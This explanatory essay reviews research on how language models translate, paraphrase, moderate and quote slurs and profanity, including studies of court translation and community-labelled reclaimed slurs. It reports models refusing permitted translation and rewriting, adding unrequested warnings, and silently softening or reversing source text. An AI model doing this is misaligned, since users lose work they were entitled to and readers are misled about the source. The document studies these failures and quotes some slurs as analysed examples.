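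Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, tended to choose softer words unless told otherwise. It translated a French post's vulgar idiom about waking up badly as "a rough awakening", but used a vulgar English adjective when the researchers added the collection's guidelines to the request. COMET, a program that compares a translation with a human one, scored the soft version 72.70 and the vulgar version 73.02, a difference the researchers considered too small to be meaningful. A developer who relied on such scores could easily miss the softening.

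Asking models to keep the profanity caused other problems. Gemma sometimes added swear words that weren't in the original. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 3% of requests without guidelines and up to 8% with them, probably because the guidelines told it to preserve profanity. Translation programs don't have to refuse. In *MultiSlav*, Kot, Koszowski and colleagues (2025) tested systems from March 2024 and found that two language models refused a few controversial sentences that Google Translate handled.

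*Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation systems for 1,600 languages, measures "added toxicity", the increase in toxicity from the source to the translation. The test flagged fewer than 1.5% of translations, and the paper concludes that the systems reliably preserve how toxic a text is. But the source sentences were harmless, so the test could catch a system that added slurs but not one that removed them.

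Softening is easier to measure in paraphrases than in translations, because the original and the paraphrase are in the same language. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, collected 599 expressions, many of them slurs or obscenities, and found on the web 23,347 sentences containing them. They asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each sentence three times, with no instruction about tone. It refused 232 of the 70,041 requests, or about one in 300.

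Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then labelled a sample of the originals and paraphrases without knowing which was which. They used four levels: formal or polite (1), informal (2), derogatory (3) and taboo (4). Slurs and insults belong to the derogatory level, and obscene language to the taboo level. For each original level, the researchers calculated

Δ = average of (level of the paraphrase − level of the original)

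A shift of −1 means that paraphrases were, on average, one level milder.

| Level of the original | Paraphrases that stayed at that level | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.70 |

When the model paraphrased taboo sentences, 51.6% became merely informal. Inconsistent labelling may explain some of this, because a sentence at the top of the scale can only move down. But it would also have moved polite sentences up from the bottom, and they hardly moved, so the model was almost certainly softening the text. The researchers didn't compare the model with people doing the same task, so it is unclear how much people would also have softened the sentences.

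Some paraphrases removed information along with the contempt. In one published example, the original greets someone with a homophobic slur. Two of the three paraphrases replace the slur with "individual", and the third uses "Hey there". Replacing the slur with its neutral counterpart would at least have shown which group it targets.

Ferrara and colleagues also tried to label the sentences automatically. The best of six small open language models matched the experts' labels on 52% of sentences, and the best older kind of classifier matched them on 55%. Several language models rated the paraphrases at about the same level as the originals, so they would have missed most of the softening.

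### When the user asks for softer text

Some users want the model to soften offensive text. For example, a website might offer to rewrite a hateful post so that its author can make the same point politely. The main failure in this task is refusing to rewrite the post. Changing "The Boches next door are too loud" to "The Germans next door are too loud" is a successful rewrite, although a careful editor might ask whether the complaint needs to mention the neighbours' nationality.

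Im and colleagues asked nine models to do this kind of rewriting. The models refused between 2.7% and 32.5% of posts, depending on the model and the collection of posts. These figures include replies that rewrote the post but added moral advice. The models were less reliable on the more toxic posts, which most needed rewriting.

The researchers also compared refusals across the groups that posts targeted. For each category c, they calculated a bias ratio:

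R = (share of refused posts in category c) ÷ (share of all posts in category c)

On average, models refused posts that target people for their nationality 1.63 times as often as posts overall. At that ratio, a model that refused 20% of all posts would refuse about 33% of those about nationality. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology. Models refused posts about gender and sex less often than average, with a ratio of 0.81.

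"Boche" is a slur about nationality, so a user who wanted a politer version of the soldier's letter might not get one. However, the ratio doesn't separate the effect of the group targeted from that of toxicity. If posts about nationality were also more hateful than the others, the models might have been reacting to the hatefulness.

Im and colleagues conclude that swear words mattered less than overall toxicity. Swear words appeared in about half of the refused posts in one collection, about 60% in another and only about 20% in the third. Models therefore often refused posts without swear words, but these figures are weak evidence about how much swearing matters. If swear words appeared in 10% of all posts in a collection and 20% of the refused ones, models would be refusing posts with swearing at twice the average rate. The researchers could have settled this by calculating the same ratio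 for swear words that they used for target groups.

Refusal rates also differed between languages, with one model refusing more than 40% of the Spanish posts. But the posts in each language came from different collections, so the language may not be the cause.

### Translating for a criminal court

Refusals also interfere with court work. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs small language models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries in the country's official languages. Its criminal cases include detailed accounts of violence and sexual abuse, which can make a model refuse or attach a warning. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents a test, built from the court's published rulings, that measures how often this happens.

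The researchers started with 648 passages that contained at least one word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms. Three language models compared the passages in pairs to rank them by severity, and the researchers kept the top 100. They produced each passage in French, German, Italian and English, then varied the task, the output language and the language of the instruction. They ran the resulting 5,200 prompts three times on each of five open models.

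| Model | Summaries refused | Translations refused | Summaries with a warning | Translations with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

Gemma almost never refused, but it added an unrequested warning to more than a quarter of its translations. It would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that counted only refusals. The court's staff know that the material is disturbing, and the researchers worry that a warning could look like an attempt to influence how the staff judge the case. An interpreter would make the same mistake by stopping to tell the judge that a witness's story was horrific.

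Refusals and warnings varied widely with the output language. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% into German. Gemma attached warnings to 41.2% of translations into English and to 20% to 24% of those into the other languages. The researchers suggest that developers apply safety training unevenly across languages. Models also refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the passage rather than the language of the translation. For the same passages, this made the odds of refusal about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS.

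The refusals and warnings were partly random. Across the five models, 18.9% of prompts led to a refusal or a warning at least once in three attempts, but only 6.0% did so every time. A clerk who is refused a translation may therefore get one by asking again.

These results don't show how models handle slurs. Of the 100 passages, 89 describe sexual offences or abuse of minors and 11 describe physical violence. The original 648 could include passages about insults or discrimination, but ranking by severity left none of these in the final 100. The figures also reflect the hardest material the researchers could find, not the court's ordinary work. Wuhrmann and colleagues reduced refusals by telling a model about its role at the court and by modifying the model, though the modification also made it less resistant to harmful requests.

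The researchers also tried to measure softening by asking three language models to judge whether each answer had deliberately toned down the explicit details. For refusals, the judges' agreement was about 0.98 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For softening, it was 0.40 on summaries and 0.05 on translations, so the researchers dropped the measure. The judges flagged very few translations, and agreement scores tend to be low when a label is rare, so there may have been little softening in the translations. Summaries are harder to judge because they have to leave things out. The researchers read some of Llama's summaries and found that it had sometimes omitted crucial details of the offence.

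### Errors that read well

*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports that readers often prefer human translations of fiction and warns that machine translation can look acceptable while changing the experience of reading a book.

*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) studied subtitles for five Soviet comedies, concentrating on 71 lines that Russian speakers still quote. In one film, a kindly kindergarten director introduces himself as the big bad wolf in a rhyming couplet. Without help, models nearly always translated the line accurately but without the rhyme, which ruined the joke. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 improved considerably when given a short analysis of why each line mattered. The lines weren't chosen for swearing, but a scene can also depend on an offensive word. A user who tells the model that the soldier's contempt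 matters may get a better translation, though someone who can't read the letter may not know to do this.

Models can also alter historical documents that they are only supposed to copy. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that read images of old Uruguayan documents and found that some corrected the original spelling, though inconsistently. One model corrected "avejas" but left "permamentes" alone. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), a model meant to correct scanning errors changed the correct Latin "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores". Neither study looked at offensive words, but a model that replaces unfamiliar words with more ordinary ones could remove an obsolete slur from an archive without anyone intending to censor it.

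Automatic checking may become more useful as models improve. *CineSubBench* (2026) tested whether models could find strong, crude, mild and religious language in English film subtitles. The model Sol found 96.3% of the relevant lines, but only 70.9% of the lines it flagged were correct. A program could search an original and its translation this way and report any offensive line without a counterpart. It would still need to compare severity, because "wretched" and "damn" might both count as mild language.

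### Is silent softening worse than refusal?

A historian who can't read French might ask a model to translate 1,000 letters by soldiers, 100 of which are full of contempt for Germans. If the model refuses to translate 50 of those 100, the historian has 950 translations and a list of 50 letters to give to a human translator. If the model softens those 50 instead, the historian has 1,000 fluent translations with no sign that any were altered, and will probably conclude that only 50 of the letters express contempt.

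Refusal is better here only if the historian keeps track of it. If a program discards the refused letters, the rest will make the archive seem milder than it is. A similar problem can arise in moderation systems that translate posts into English before checking them with an English toxicity classifier. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) points out that when the translation model refuses, the toxic post never reaches the classifier. Developers can count these refusals and send the posts elsewhere. A softened translation would reach the classifier but might pass as harmless, which is why *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) set out to preserve harmful expressions in translation.

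For some readers, a softened translation is still better than a refusal. Someone who wants to know when the Germans shelled the village can find out if the model translates "Boches" as "Germans", but not if it refuses to translate the letter. A person with an urgent message and no other translator may also prefer a softened version to none. A refusal can mislead too, by suggesting that a letter is more shocking than it is. But readers need to know that a translation has been softened to decide whether it is good enough.

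Models differ in which of these failures they tend towards. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise pairs of documents that were identical except for one claim, which was true in one version and false or harmful in the other. On sensitive topics such as health misinformation and social bias, one version of the open model Tulu 3 silently reported the opposite of the objectionable claim in 46.9% of its summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 1.3% of cases but refused in 46.6%. The researchers call refusal "fully detectable", whereas a reader of a reversed summary comes away with the wrong belief about the source.

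Before preference training, Tulu had reversed only 6.2% of these claims. With real social media posts about health, however, models almost never reversed a claim. They mostly weakened it, which is closer to softening a swear word. The study covered objectionable claims, not offensive words, and the researchers say translation still needs testing.

They counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim accurately and then added a separate disclaimer. A translator can do something similar by softening a word and saying so. A note such as "the original has a stronger swear word here" would let the historian decide whether to look further. The warnings in the Swiss study, by contrast, alerted court staff to disturbing content but did not indicate whether the translation was accurate.

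Developers who ask for a clean translation may remove such notes by accident. When Zahraei and colleagues told models to report the source without adding any knowledge, opinion or judgement, one model stopped adding its disclaimers and became less faithful on some topics. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), the researchers discarded five translations because the model had added commentary. One was correct and had a note explaining an informal spelling, which might have helped someone who couldn't read the original.

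## Telling abuse from quotation, counterspeech and reclaimed speech

Moderation is the hardest test of whether a model understands offensive language, because posts containing the same slur can call for opposite decisions. Someone who wants a letter translated can explain what the translation is for, but a moderator often has nothing except the post. Suppose that five pupils at Hermione Granger's school write about the word "mudblood":

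| Post | What the writer does with the word | Should it stay up? |
|---|---|---|
| "Go home, mudblood." | Uses it to attack Hermione | No |
| "A boy on the train shouted 'mudblood' at me." | Mentions it to report abuse | Yes |
| "'Mudblood' is a vile word. Leave her alone." | Mentions it to condemn the attack | Yes |
| "Morning, fellow mudbloods!" (from one muggle-born pupil to others) | Uses it as a friendly greeting | Yes |
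| "I would never say 'mudblood' to you. 'Mudblood', 'mudblood', 'mudblood'." | Mentions it as cover for a taunt | No |

A filter that removed every post containing the word would get two of the five right. A filter that removed every use and kept every mention would get only three right, because it would wrongly remove the greeting and keep the taunt.

The post defending Hermione is counterspeech, speech that answers or condemns hateful speech, often by quoting it. If a platform leaves the attack up, Hermione remains exposed to it, but removing the defence or the report from the train silences the people who object to the abuse.

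### What Meta's rules allow

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads bans content that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs". It defines slurs as words that inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation, often because of their ties to historical discrimination and violence. National origin is a protected characteristic, so the policy could cover "Boche", though it is debatable whether that word still intimidates anyone.

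The policy allows people to share a slur, or somebody else's hateful speech, to condemn it or report on it. They may also use a slur about themselves or in an empowering way. Both exceptions depend on a clear intention. The policy states: "where intention is unclear, we may remove content". A separate exception allows satire that mocks the offensive material or attributes it to someone else to mock them.

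The wording of the ban comes close to the distinction between using a word and mentioning it. The ban covers describing people with a slur, which is a use, so a post that only discusses the word arguably doesn't break the rule. Reclaimed slurs do need the exception, because the pupil who greets fellow mudbloods is describing people with the word.

The great-grandchild who winces at "Boches" has made the intention fairly clear. If the post had stopped at "in every letter home", a moderator would have had to guess it. The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has said that users don't need to state their intention explicitly. In the same decision, it applied two exceptions to a single post, one for self-reference and one for quoting hate speech to condemn it.

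Meta doesn't always follow its own exceptions. Meta acknowledges in *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) that it wrongly removed five posts, which it says it restored after the Board raised the cases. One was a podcast clip in which a Greek drag queen described herself with a slur for gay men. Another was an Indian video about a 19th-century revolutionary whose name includes a word that people have used as a caste slur. Because the Board selected these cases, they don't show how often Meta makes this mistake.

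### Rebuttals that repeat what they reject

Gligorić and colleagues made the first substantial measurement of how this confusion affects counterspeech. They collected 1,826 pairs of posts, each with a hateful or false statement and a reply that challenged it. The longest run of words a reply shared with the statement averaged between three and four words. One hateful post complained that schools were force-feeding children Islam, and the reply asked what the writer meant by "being forced fed".

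In separate tests, the researchers asked OpenAI's models whether the writer of each text was using or mentioning the problematic language, and whether the text was hateful or misinformative. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate, with a margin of error of nearly nine percentage points, and mistook use for mention in 4.44% of the hateful posts.

GPT-4 did better when asked directly about hate, wrongly flagging 8.89% of the replies. It evidently labeled some replies harmless even when it had misclassified their wording as use. But the two kinds of mistake tended to occur together. Across hate and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.78% of the replies in which it had misclassified mention as use, compared with 4.54% of those it had classified correctly.

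That difference doesn't prove that one mistake caused the other, since a confusingly worded reply could cause both. An experiment with prompts gives better evidence. Gligorić and colleagues tried adding an instruction that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, adding examples of use and mention, or adding both plus a request to reason step by step.

| Help given to GPT-4 | Replies wrongly flagged as hateful | Hateful posts caught |
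|---|---|---|
| None | 8.89% | 80.00% |
| Instruction | 5.41% | 79.81% |
| Examples | 5.02% | 79.81% |
| Instruction, examples and step-by-step reasoning | 1.55% | 77.61% |

The full prompt removed more than four fifths of the false flags but lowered detection by about 2.4 percentage points. Some of the gain may have come from the step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers did not test alone. But the instruction and the examples each helped without it, so teaching the distinction seems to work.

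Their findings also suggest what misleads the models. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.15% of replies to hate against Jewish people, compared with 1.18% of replies to hate against women. It was less likely to mistake a correction for misinformation when the writer rejected the claim bluntly, with words such as "fake" or "lying".

Surprisingly, GPT-4 wrongly flagged replies to hate more often when they contained quotation marks (28.57%) than when they did not (7.23%). The researchers suggest that people who quote word for word tend to repeat more severe language. But the percentages match 2 of 7 replies and 6 of 83, so the evidence for hate is very weak. The same pattern appeared for misinformation, where slightly more replies contained quotation marks.

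The published examples mostly repeat hateful claims rather than slurs. A reply that repeats a claim usually has to argue with it, which gives a model plenty of evidence about the writer's attitude. A reply to a slur may be only a few words long, which gives the model less evidence.

### Newer tests

In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) wrote pairs of test sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In 72 of the pairs, one sentence directs a slur at a woman and the other condemns calling her that. Both contain the same masked slur, so a program can't tell them apart by looking for it.

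A system got credit for a pair only if it labelled both sentences correctly. This is stricter than accuracy, because a program that flagged every slur would label half of the sentences correctly but get no pairs right. The best of five simple classifiers labelled 93% of the sentences correctly and got 82% of the pairs right.

An unnamed frontier language model got every sentence in the test right. But the sentences came from clean templates, and the model had helped create the test and had seen its design. Yadav and Bhardwaj call the result an optimistic ceiling.

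Some of the test's labels are also questionable. The main example of abusive use translates as "She was called [SLUR]", and its harmless counterpart as "Calling a woman [SLUR] is wrong". But a friend or witness reporting the abuse could also say the first sentence. The frontier model marked two templates of this kind as borderline because they reported a slur without condemning it. A system trained on these labels might learn to treat a victim's words as quotation only if the victim adds a moral comment.

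Yadav and Bhardwaj also found that masking slurs in test data can reveal the correct labels. In an existing collection of 500 comments, placeholders had replaced slurs only in the misogynistic comments. A rule that flagged any comment with a placeholder scored 100% while ignoring the rest of the text.

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a more recent model than GPT-4, still leans towards flagging too much. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had it label about 7,800 machine-written texts that people had already labelled. It called 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless, though the collection had only slightly more harmless texts than hateful ones. The study didn't specifically test quotation, so its results don't show how many of those errors came from confusing use with mention.

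Websites often buy moderation as a service, and the services make similar mistakes. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five of these services with about five million queries. On a collection of short, explicit posts, the services wrongly flagged 41% to 77% of the harmless ones. The researchers read a sample of 928 false flags from two collections. Depending on the service, counterspeech made up 6% to 9% of these and reclaimed slurs up to 10%.

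Those shares show that the services make both mistakes, but they don't measure how likely a service is to flag a given rebuttal. If a collection contains few rebuttals, they will make up a small share of the errors even when a service flags most of them. None of these newer studies reran Gligorić and colleagues' pairs on a current frontier model, so we don't know how far the 20% has fallen.

### Why a reclaimed slur is still a use

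Even a model that always told use from mention would get reclaimed slurs wrong if it flagged every use. The pupil who writes "Morning, fellow mudbloods!" intends to refer to other muggle-borns, so the slur is being used by Saka's definition. This use differs from Malfoy's in who is speaking, to whom and with what attitude.

Jeshion distinguishes two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, speakers use the word to express pride in their group and present it as an acceptable name for the group. In insular reclamation, members use it with each other as a sign of camaraderie, but don't accept it as a name for outsiders to use. A muggle-born rights society that called itself the Mudblood Union would be an example of pride reclamation, and the morning greeting would be an example of insular reclamation.

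In 2014, the philosopher Claudia Bianchi proposed an echoic account of reclamation, which compares it to irony. Someone who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour may be echoing a cheerful forecast while making clear that they reject it. On Bianchi's account, members of a targeted group who reclaim a slur similarly echo bigots' use of it while showing that they reject the bigots' attitude.

On this account, reclamation resembles mention, because the speaker evokes other people's use of the word. But the speaker is also using the word to refer to friends, much as a word in scare quotes is still used. The account seems to fit defiant uses better than routine ones, since friends who have greeted each other this way for years may no longer be echoing anybody. It also gives moderators little practical help, because an echo works only if the audience recognises the speaker's attitude, and that often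 depends on knowing the speaker.

### Disagreement within communities

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (April 2026), Chance, Pattichis and colleagues published 300 posts labelled by members of the targeted communities, with 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (here a slur for gay men) and the b-word (a slur for women). The 21 annotators each worked on a slur for their own community. They judged whether the slur was derogatory, whom it targeted and what purpose it served in the post. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post, first if its author belonged to the community and then if the author did not.

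The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. They agreed most on whether a slur was derogatory, but even then alpha was only 0.33 for the b-word, 0.27 for the f-word and 0.19 for the n-word.

Some of the disagreement came from missing context. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a post that said certain women "want a lemonade moment", because one recognised a likely reference to Beyoncé's album *Lemonade* and the other thought the post was nonsense. Personal history mattered too. A trans interviewee did not consider the f-word theirs to reclaim, because they associated its reclamation with gay men who are not trans.

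Chance and colleagues compared these judgements with the scores of the toxicity classifier Perspective API. Perspective gives a post one score for how likely it is to be an attack on a group, whoever wrote it. For each slur, the researchers calculated

gap = average of |share of annotators who would report the post − Perspective's score|

A gap of 0 would mean that the score always matched the share of annotators.

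| Slur | Gap if the author belongs to the community | Gap if the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores were close to the scores annotators wanted for outsiders and far from those they wanted for Black authors. Every such post scored at least 0.40. For the f-slur, Perspective's scores were about equally far from those annotators wanted for outsiders and for in-group authors. One high-scoring post was about smoking twenty cigarettes at once and used a British slang word for cigarettes that is spelled like a form of the slur.

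The annotators came from professional networks for people working in AI, and the researchers don't treat them as representative. A larger or more varied group could easily disagree more about particular posts, though it might disagree less.

### An audit of eight systems

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) later used the same 300 posts to test possible replacements for Perspective, which its makers are retiring. They tested four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective as the baseline. For each post, they compared each system's verdict of "reclaimed" or "derogatory" with the annotators' majority view.

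They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed. A system that labeled every post derogatory would agree with the annotators 41% of the time, the same rate expected by chance, so its kappa would be 0. The tested systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. They did best on the b-word, and nearly all scored below 0 on the n-word.

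WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, but its makers designed it to check requests that people send to chatbots, not posts on social media. LlamaGuard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates. This is harder to excuse because its written policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people, and a friendly greeting that uses these words does neither.

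The low scores partly reflect disagreement among the annotators. When Chance and colleagues reduced the annotations to reclaimed or not reclaimed, as the audit does, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The systems agreed most with the annotators where the annotators agreed most with each other. For the n-word, the majority label is close to random, so no system could reliably match it. Chance and Chang say the systems perform worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. This may well be true, but Perspective's uniformly high scores for the n-word are better evidence of it than the kappas are.

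They also tested whether definitions helped. In the basic prompt, they asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, and in a longer one they defined both terms. With the definitions, performance improved for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Omni-Moderation and ShieldGemma, but worsened for Llama 3 and WildChat.

The definitions had a more consistent effect on the reasons models gave. With the longer prompt, explanations for all three slurs were full of its vocabulary, such as "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride". Without it, models described the posts more specifically, for instance calling a use of the b-word playful or affectionate. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change models' justifications more than their decisions.

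A definition can raise a classifier's score without improving its judgement. ShieldGemma gives a probability of a violation but no reasons. When the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language does not break the rules, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. ShieldGemma had been flagging too much, so being more lenient overall improved its results, but also made it more likely to miss abuse.

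The comparison of prompts has a flaw. When the annotators judged reclamation, they assumed that the author belonged to the community. The longer prompt told the models to assume this too, but the basic prompt did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from sharing the annotators' assumption rather than from the definitions.

Most of the audited models date from 2024, and three of the four general-purpose ones are small. Their developers have since released much stronger models. A newer model might have learned more about how each community speaks, but it still couldn't identify who wrote a post unless someone supplied that information.

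### Would knowing the author help?

Programs trained specifically for this task can do quite well. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect reclaimed slurs in tweets about LGBTQ+ people, which attracted 19 teams. One version of the task also supplied each tweet author's profile biography.

*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) describes a system entered in this version that tried to take the author's identity into account. A language model judged from each tweet and biography whether the author seemed to belong to the LGBTQ+ community or support it. Tedeschini and Fasulo trained one network on those judgements and combined it with another for detecting hate speech. On the official test, the system's F1 score was 0.85 in Italian and 0.70 in Spanish.

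In their own trials, however, the combined system did no better than a single network trained directly on the task. Information about authors may still be useful, because the single network was also given the biographies. The trials show only that estimating identity as a separate step added nothing to what the network could already learn from the same text.

Guessing users' identities would be risky even if it helped. A platform would have to keep estimates of its users' sexuality or race, and people who did not announce their identity would get less protection. Chance and colleagues oppose guessing identity because it supports surveillance. Chance and Chang suggest sending posts whose meaning depends on the speaker's identity to human reviewers. Reviewers can look at the rest of a conversation, but if they disagree as much as the annotators did, whether a post stays up may depend on who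 reviews it.

### What an error rate means for 10,000 posts

A small false positive rate can still remove many harmless posts. If a platform checks N posts and a share h of them is harmless, then

harmless posts removed = N × h × false positive rate

Suppose a platform checks posts containing a slur and makes errors at the same rates as GPT-4 did on Gligorić and colleagues' pairs. With no teaching prompt, it would wrongly flag 8.89% of harmless posts and miss 20% of abusive ones. With the full teaching prompt, it would wrongly flag 1.55% and miss 22.39%.

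The share of harmless posts varies greatly between collections. About 59% of posts in the community-annotated collection counted as reclaimed, compared with about 15% of the Spanish tweets that Tedeschini and Fasulo used. Some of the remaining tweets may have been harmless for other reasons. The table uses both figures.

| Harmless posts among the 10,000 | Prompt | Harmless posts removed | Abusive posts missed |
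|---|---|---|---|
| 5,900 | No help | 525 | 820 |
| 5,900 | Full teaching prompt | 91 | 918 |
| 1,500 | No help | 133 | 1,700 |
| 1,500 | Full teaching prompt | 23 | 1,903 |

When 5,900 posts are harmless, the teaching prompt saves more than 430 of them from wrongful removal and lets through 98 more abusive posts. When only 1,500 are harmless, it saves 110 and lets through 203 more abusive posts. The number saved equals the number of additional abusive posts let through when just under a quarter of the posts are harmless. For a platform that considers a missed attack worse than a wrongly removed rebuttal, the prompt is worth using only if the harmless share is higher than that.

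These numbers are only illustrative, because GPT-4's error rates come from rebuttals that mostly repeated claims. Reclaimed slurs are probably harder. The best service on Hartmann and colleagues' short, explicit posts had a 41% false positive rate. At that rate, the platform would remove about 2,400 of the 5,900 harmless posts.

The removals would also fall mainly on people who often quote or reclaim slurs. The Oversight Board warns that enforcement which ignores the exceptions particularly affects minority and marginalised groups. Suppose a muggle-born pupil greets friends as mudbloods in 50 posts a year, and errors are independent. At a false positive rate of 1.55%, the chance of losing at least one post is 1 − 0.9845⁵⁰, or about 54%. At 8.89%, it is about 99%. Real errors are not independent, because a model that misclassifies one greeting will probably misclassify the next, so some pupils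 might lose nearly all of their greetings and others none.

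## What the rule against saying offensive words should be

A model that explains, translates or writes fiction, unlike one that only moderates, needs a rule about which offensive words it may write itself. For slurs, developers have four main options:

- a total ban, under which the model never writes the word but may describe or mask it;
- a mention-only rule, under which it may quote and discuss the word but never use it;
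- a necessity rule, under which it mentions the word only when the task needs it, and otherwise masks it or leaves it out;
- case-by-case judgement, with no fixed rule.

### Arguments for and against each rule

A total ban is the easiest to enforce. A program can search the output for banned spellings, and selective loss can train a model not to write the words. Nobody has to judge the user's purpose, so a user can't get around the ban by inventing an acceptable one. *Sweary AI* (Wilton, 2026) describes a similar approach at IBM. In 2011 a researcher fed the company's question-answering computer, Watson, the *Urban Dictionary*, an online slang dictionary, to teach it casual expressions. Watson started using a swear word in its answers, and the team added filters to remove profanity from its output.

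Prohibitionism and the Articulation Account both support a total ban, because on both views the mere appearance of a slur can offend. The strongest objection is that some tasks require the word itself. *Philosophical Reflections on “the Filthiest, Dirtiest, Nastiest Word in the English Language”* (Burgess-Jackson, 2022) describes a Connecticut trial for breach of the peace in which a Black parking officer testified that a white driver, angry about a ticket, had directed the n-word at him twice, the second time louder. If the officer had testified through an interpreter who said only "an insult", the court would have lost important evidence.

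The mention-only rule would let the interpreter say the word. It fits the content theory on which a slur is not offensive when quoted, and it lets a model answer any honest question about language. But quoted slurs sometimes hurt, and a speaker can insult someone while claiming only to quote, like the pupil who taunts Hermione by repeating the word he says he would never call her. The rule also doesn't limit how many slurs a model may quote or require a good reason for quoting them.

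The necessity rule adds that limit. It fits the theories on which a quoted slur still reminds readers of its meaning or sets off bad associations, because on those theories quoting does some harm and needs a reason. The main difficulty is deciding what a task needs. Masking also has drawbacks. Burgess-Jackson concedes that a placeholder still forces readers to think of the slur, and a masked word in a translated letter can make a soldier look more polite than he was.

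Burgess-Jackson argues for judging each case separately. He offers counterexamples to the view that saying the n-word is always wrong, to the view that it never is, and to three more plausible principles in between. He concludes that no single principle works and proposes an approach inspired by W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who thought that people have several basic duties and must weigh them when they conflict. This approach fits Jeshion's view that slurs offend through several mechanisms, whose strength could vary from case to case.

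Weighing each case is difficult for a model, which has to do it thousands of times a day and often with little context. OpenAI says it writes down default rules partly because working out every trade-off as it arises is impractical and makes a model's behaviour less predictable. In the Swiss court tests, models often refused a request on one attempt and accepted the same request on another.

### Quoting slurs in class

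People in universities disagree about the same question. The law professors Randall Kennedy and Eugene Volokh have defended teachers who quote slurs from court cases and historical documents. They argue that mentioning a word is different from using it, and that it is valuable to show students what a source actually says.

Burgess-Jackson sides with Volokh and lists a dozen questions that scholars might ask about the n-word, including where it came from, how its meaning has changed and whether the law protects people who say it. He understands why using the word offends people but not why the mere sight or sound of it should. Even so, he writes "joker" throughout and asks readers to substitute the real word. He says he does this to avoid distracting readers from his argument, not as a moral concession.

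His article is good evidence that a writer can discuss a slur at length without writing it. But the placeholder works only because, as he remarks, readers already know which word he means, and a pupil or someone learning English might not know it.

In *No Harm, Still Foul*, DiFranco and Morgan (2023) argue that uttering a slur can be wrong even if it hurts nobody. They imagine two bigots exchanging slurs in private. Neither takes offence, and both are already as prejudiced as they could be, so the words have no bad effects. DiFranco and Morgan still think the bigots act wrongly, because the bigots express contempt for people who don't deserve it. They hold that expressing a morally defective derogatory attitude is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong.

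DiFranco and Morgan use "expressing an attitude" to mean both showing it and endorsing it. A patient who tells a therapist "I hate gay people" to report a feeling they want to lose shows the attitude without endorsing it. Most quotation also shows an attitude without endorsing it. They see nothing wrong with a witness who repeats a slur in court, or with a teacher who sincerely wants a child to learn that a word is off limits.

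But they think a quotation can also endorse the attitude. At a rally in 2016, Donald Trump scolded a supporter for shouting a vulgar insult about his rival Ted Cruz, then repeated it to the crowd. He was only quoting, but the quotation had no serious purpose, and his record of insulting opponents made his disapproval hard to believe. For slurs, DiFranco and Morgan ask whether a member of the targeted group could reasonably take the act as disparaging. By that test, a speaker who quotes a slur for no good reason can't escape blame just by saying they were only mentioning it.

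They also think that scholars need to quote slurs less often than they do. A philosopher who wants to show that some slurs are metaphors may have to print an example, but one mild example is enough. Quoting the n-word would rarely, if ever, be justified. They take more seriously an argument from Elisabeth Camp, who prints slurs because she believes readers can't understand their force without feeling it.

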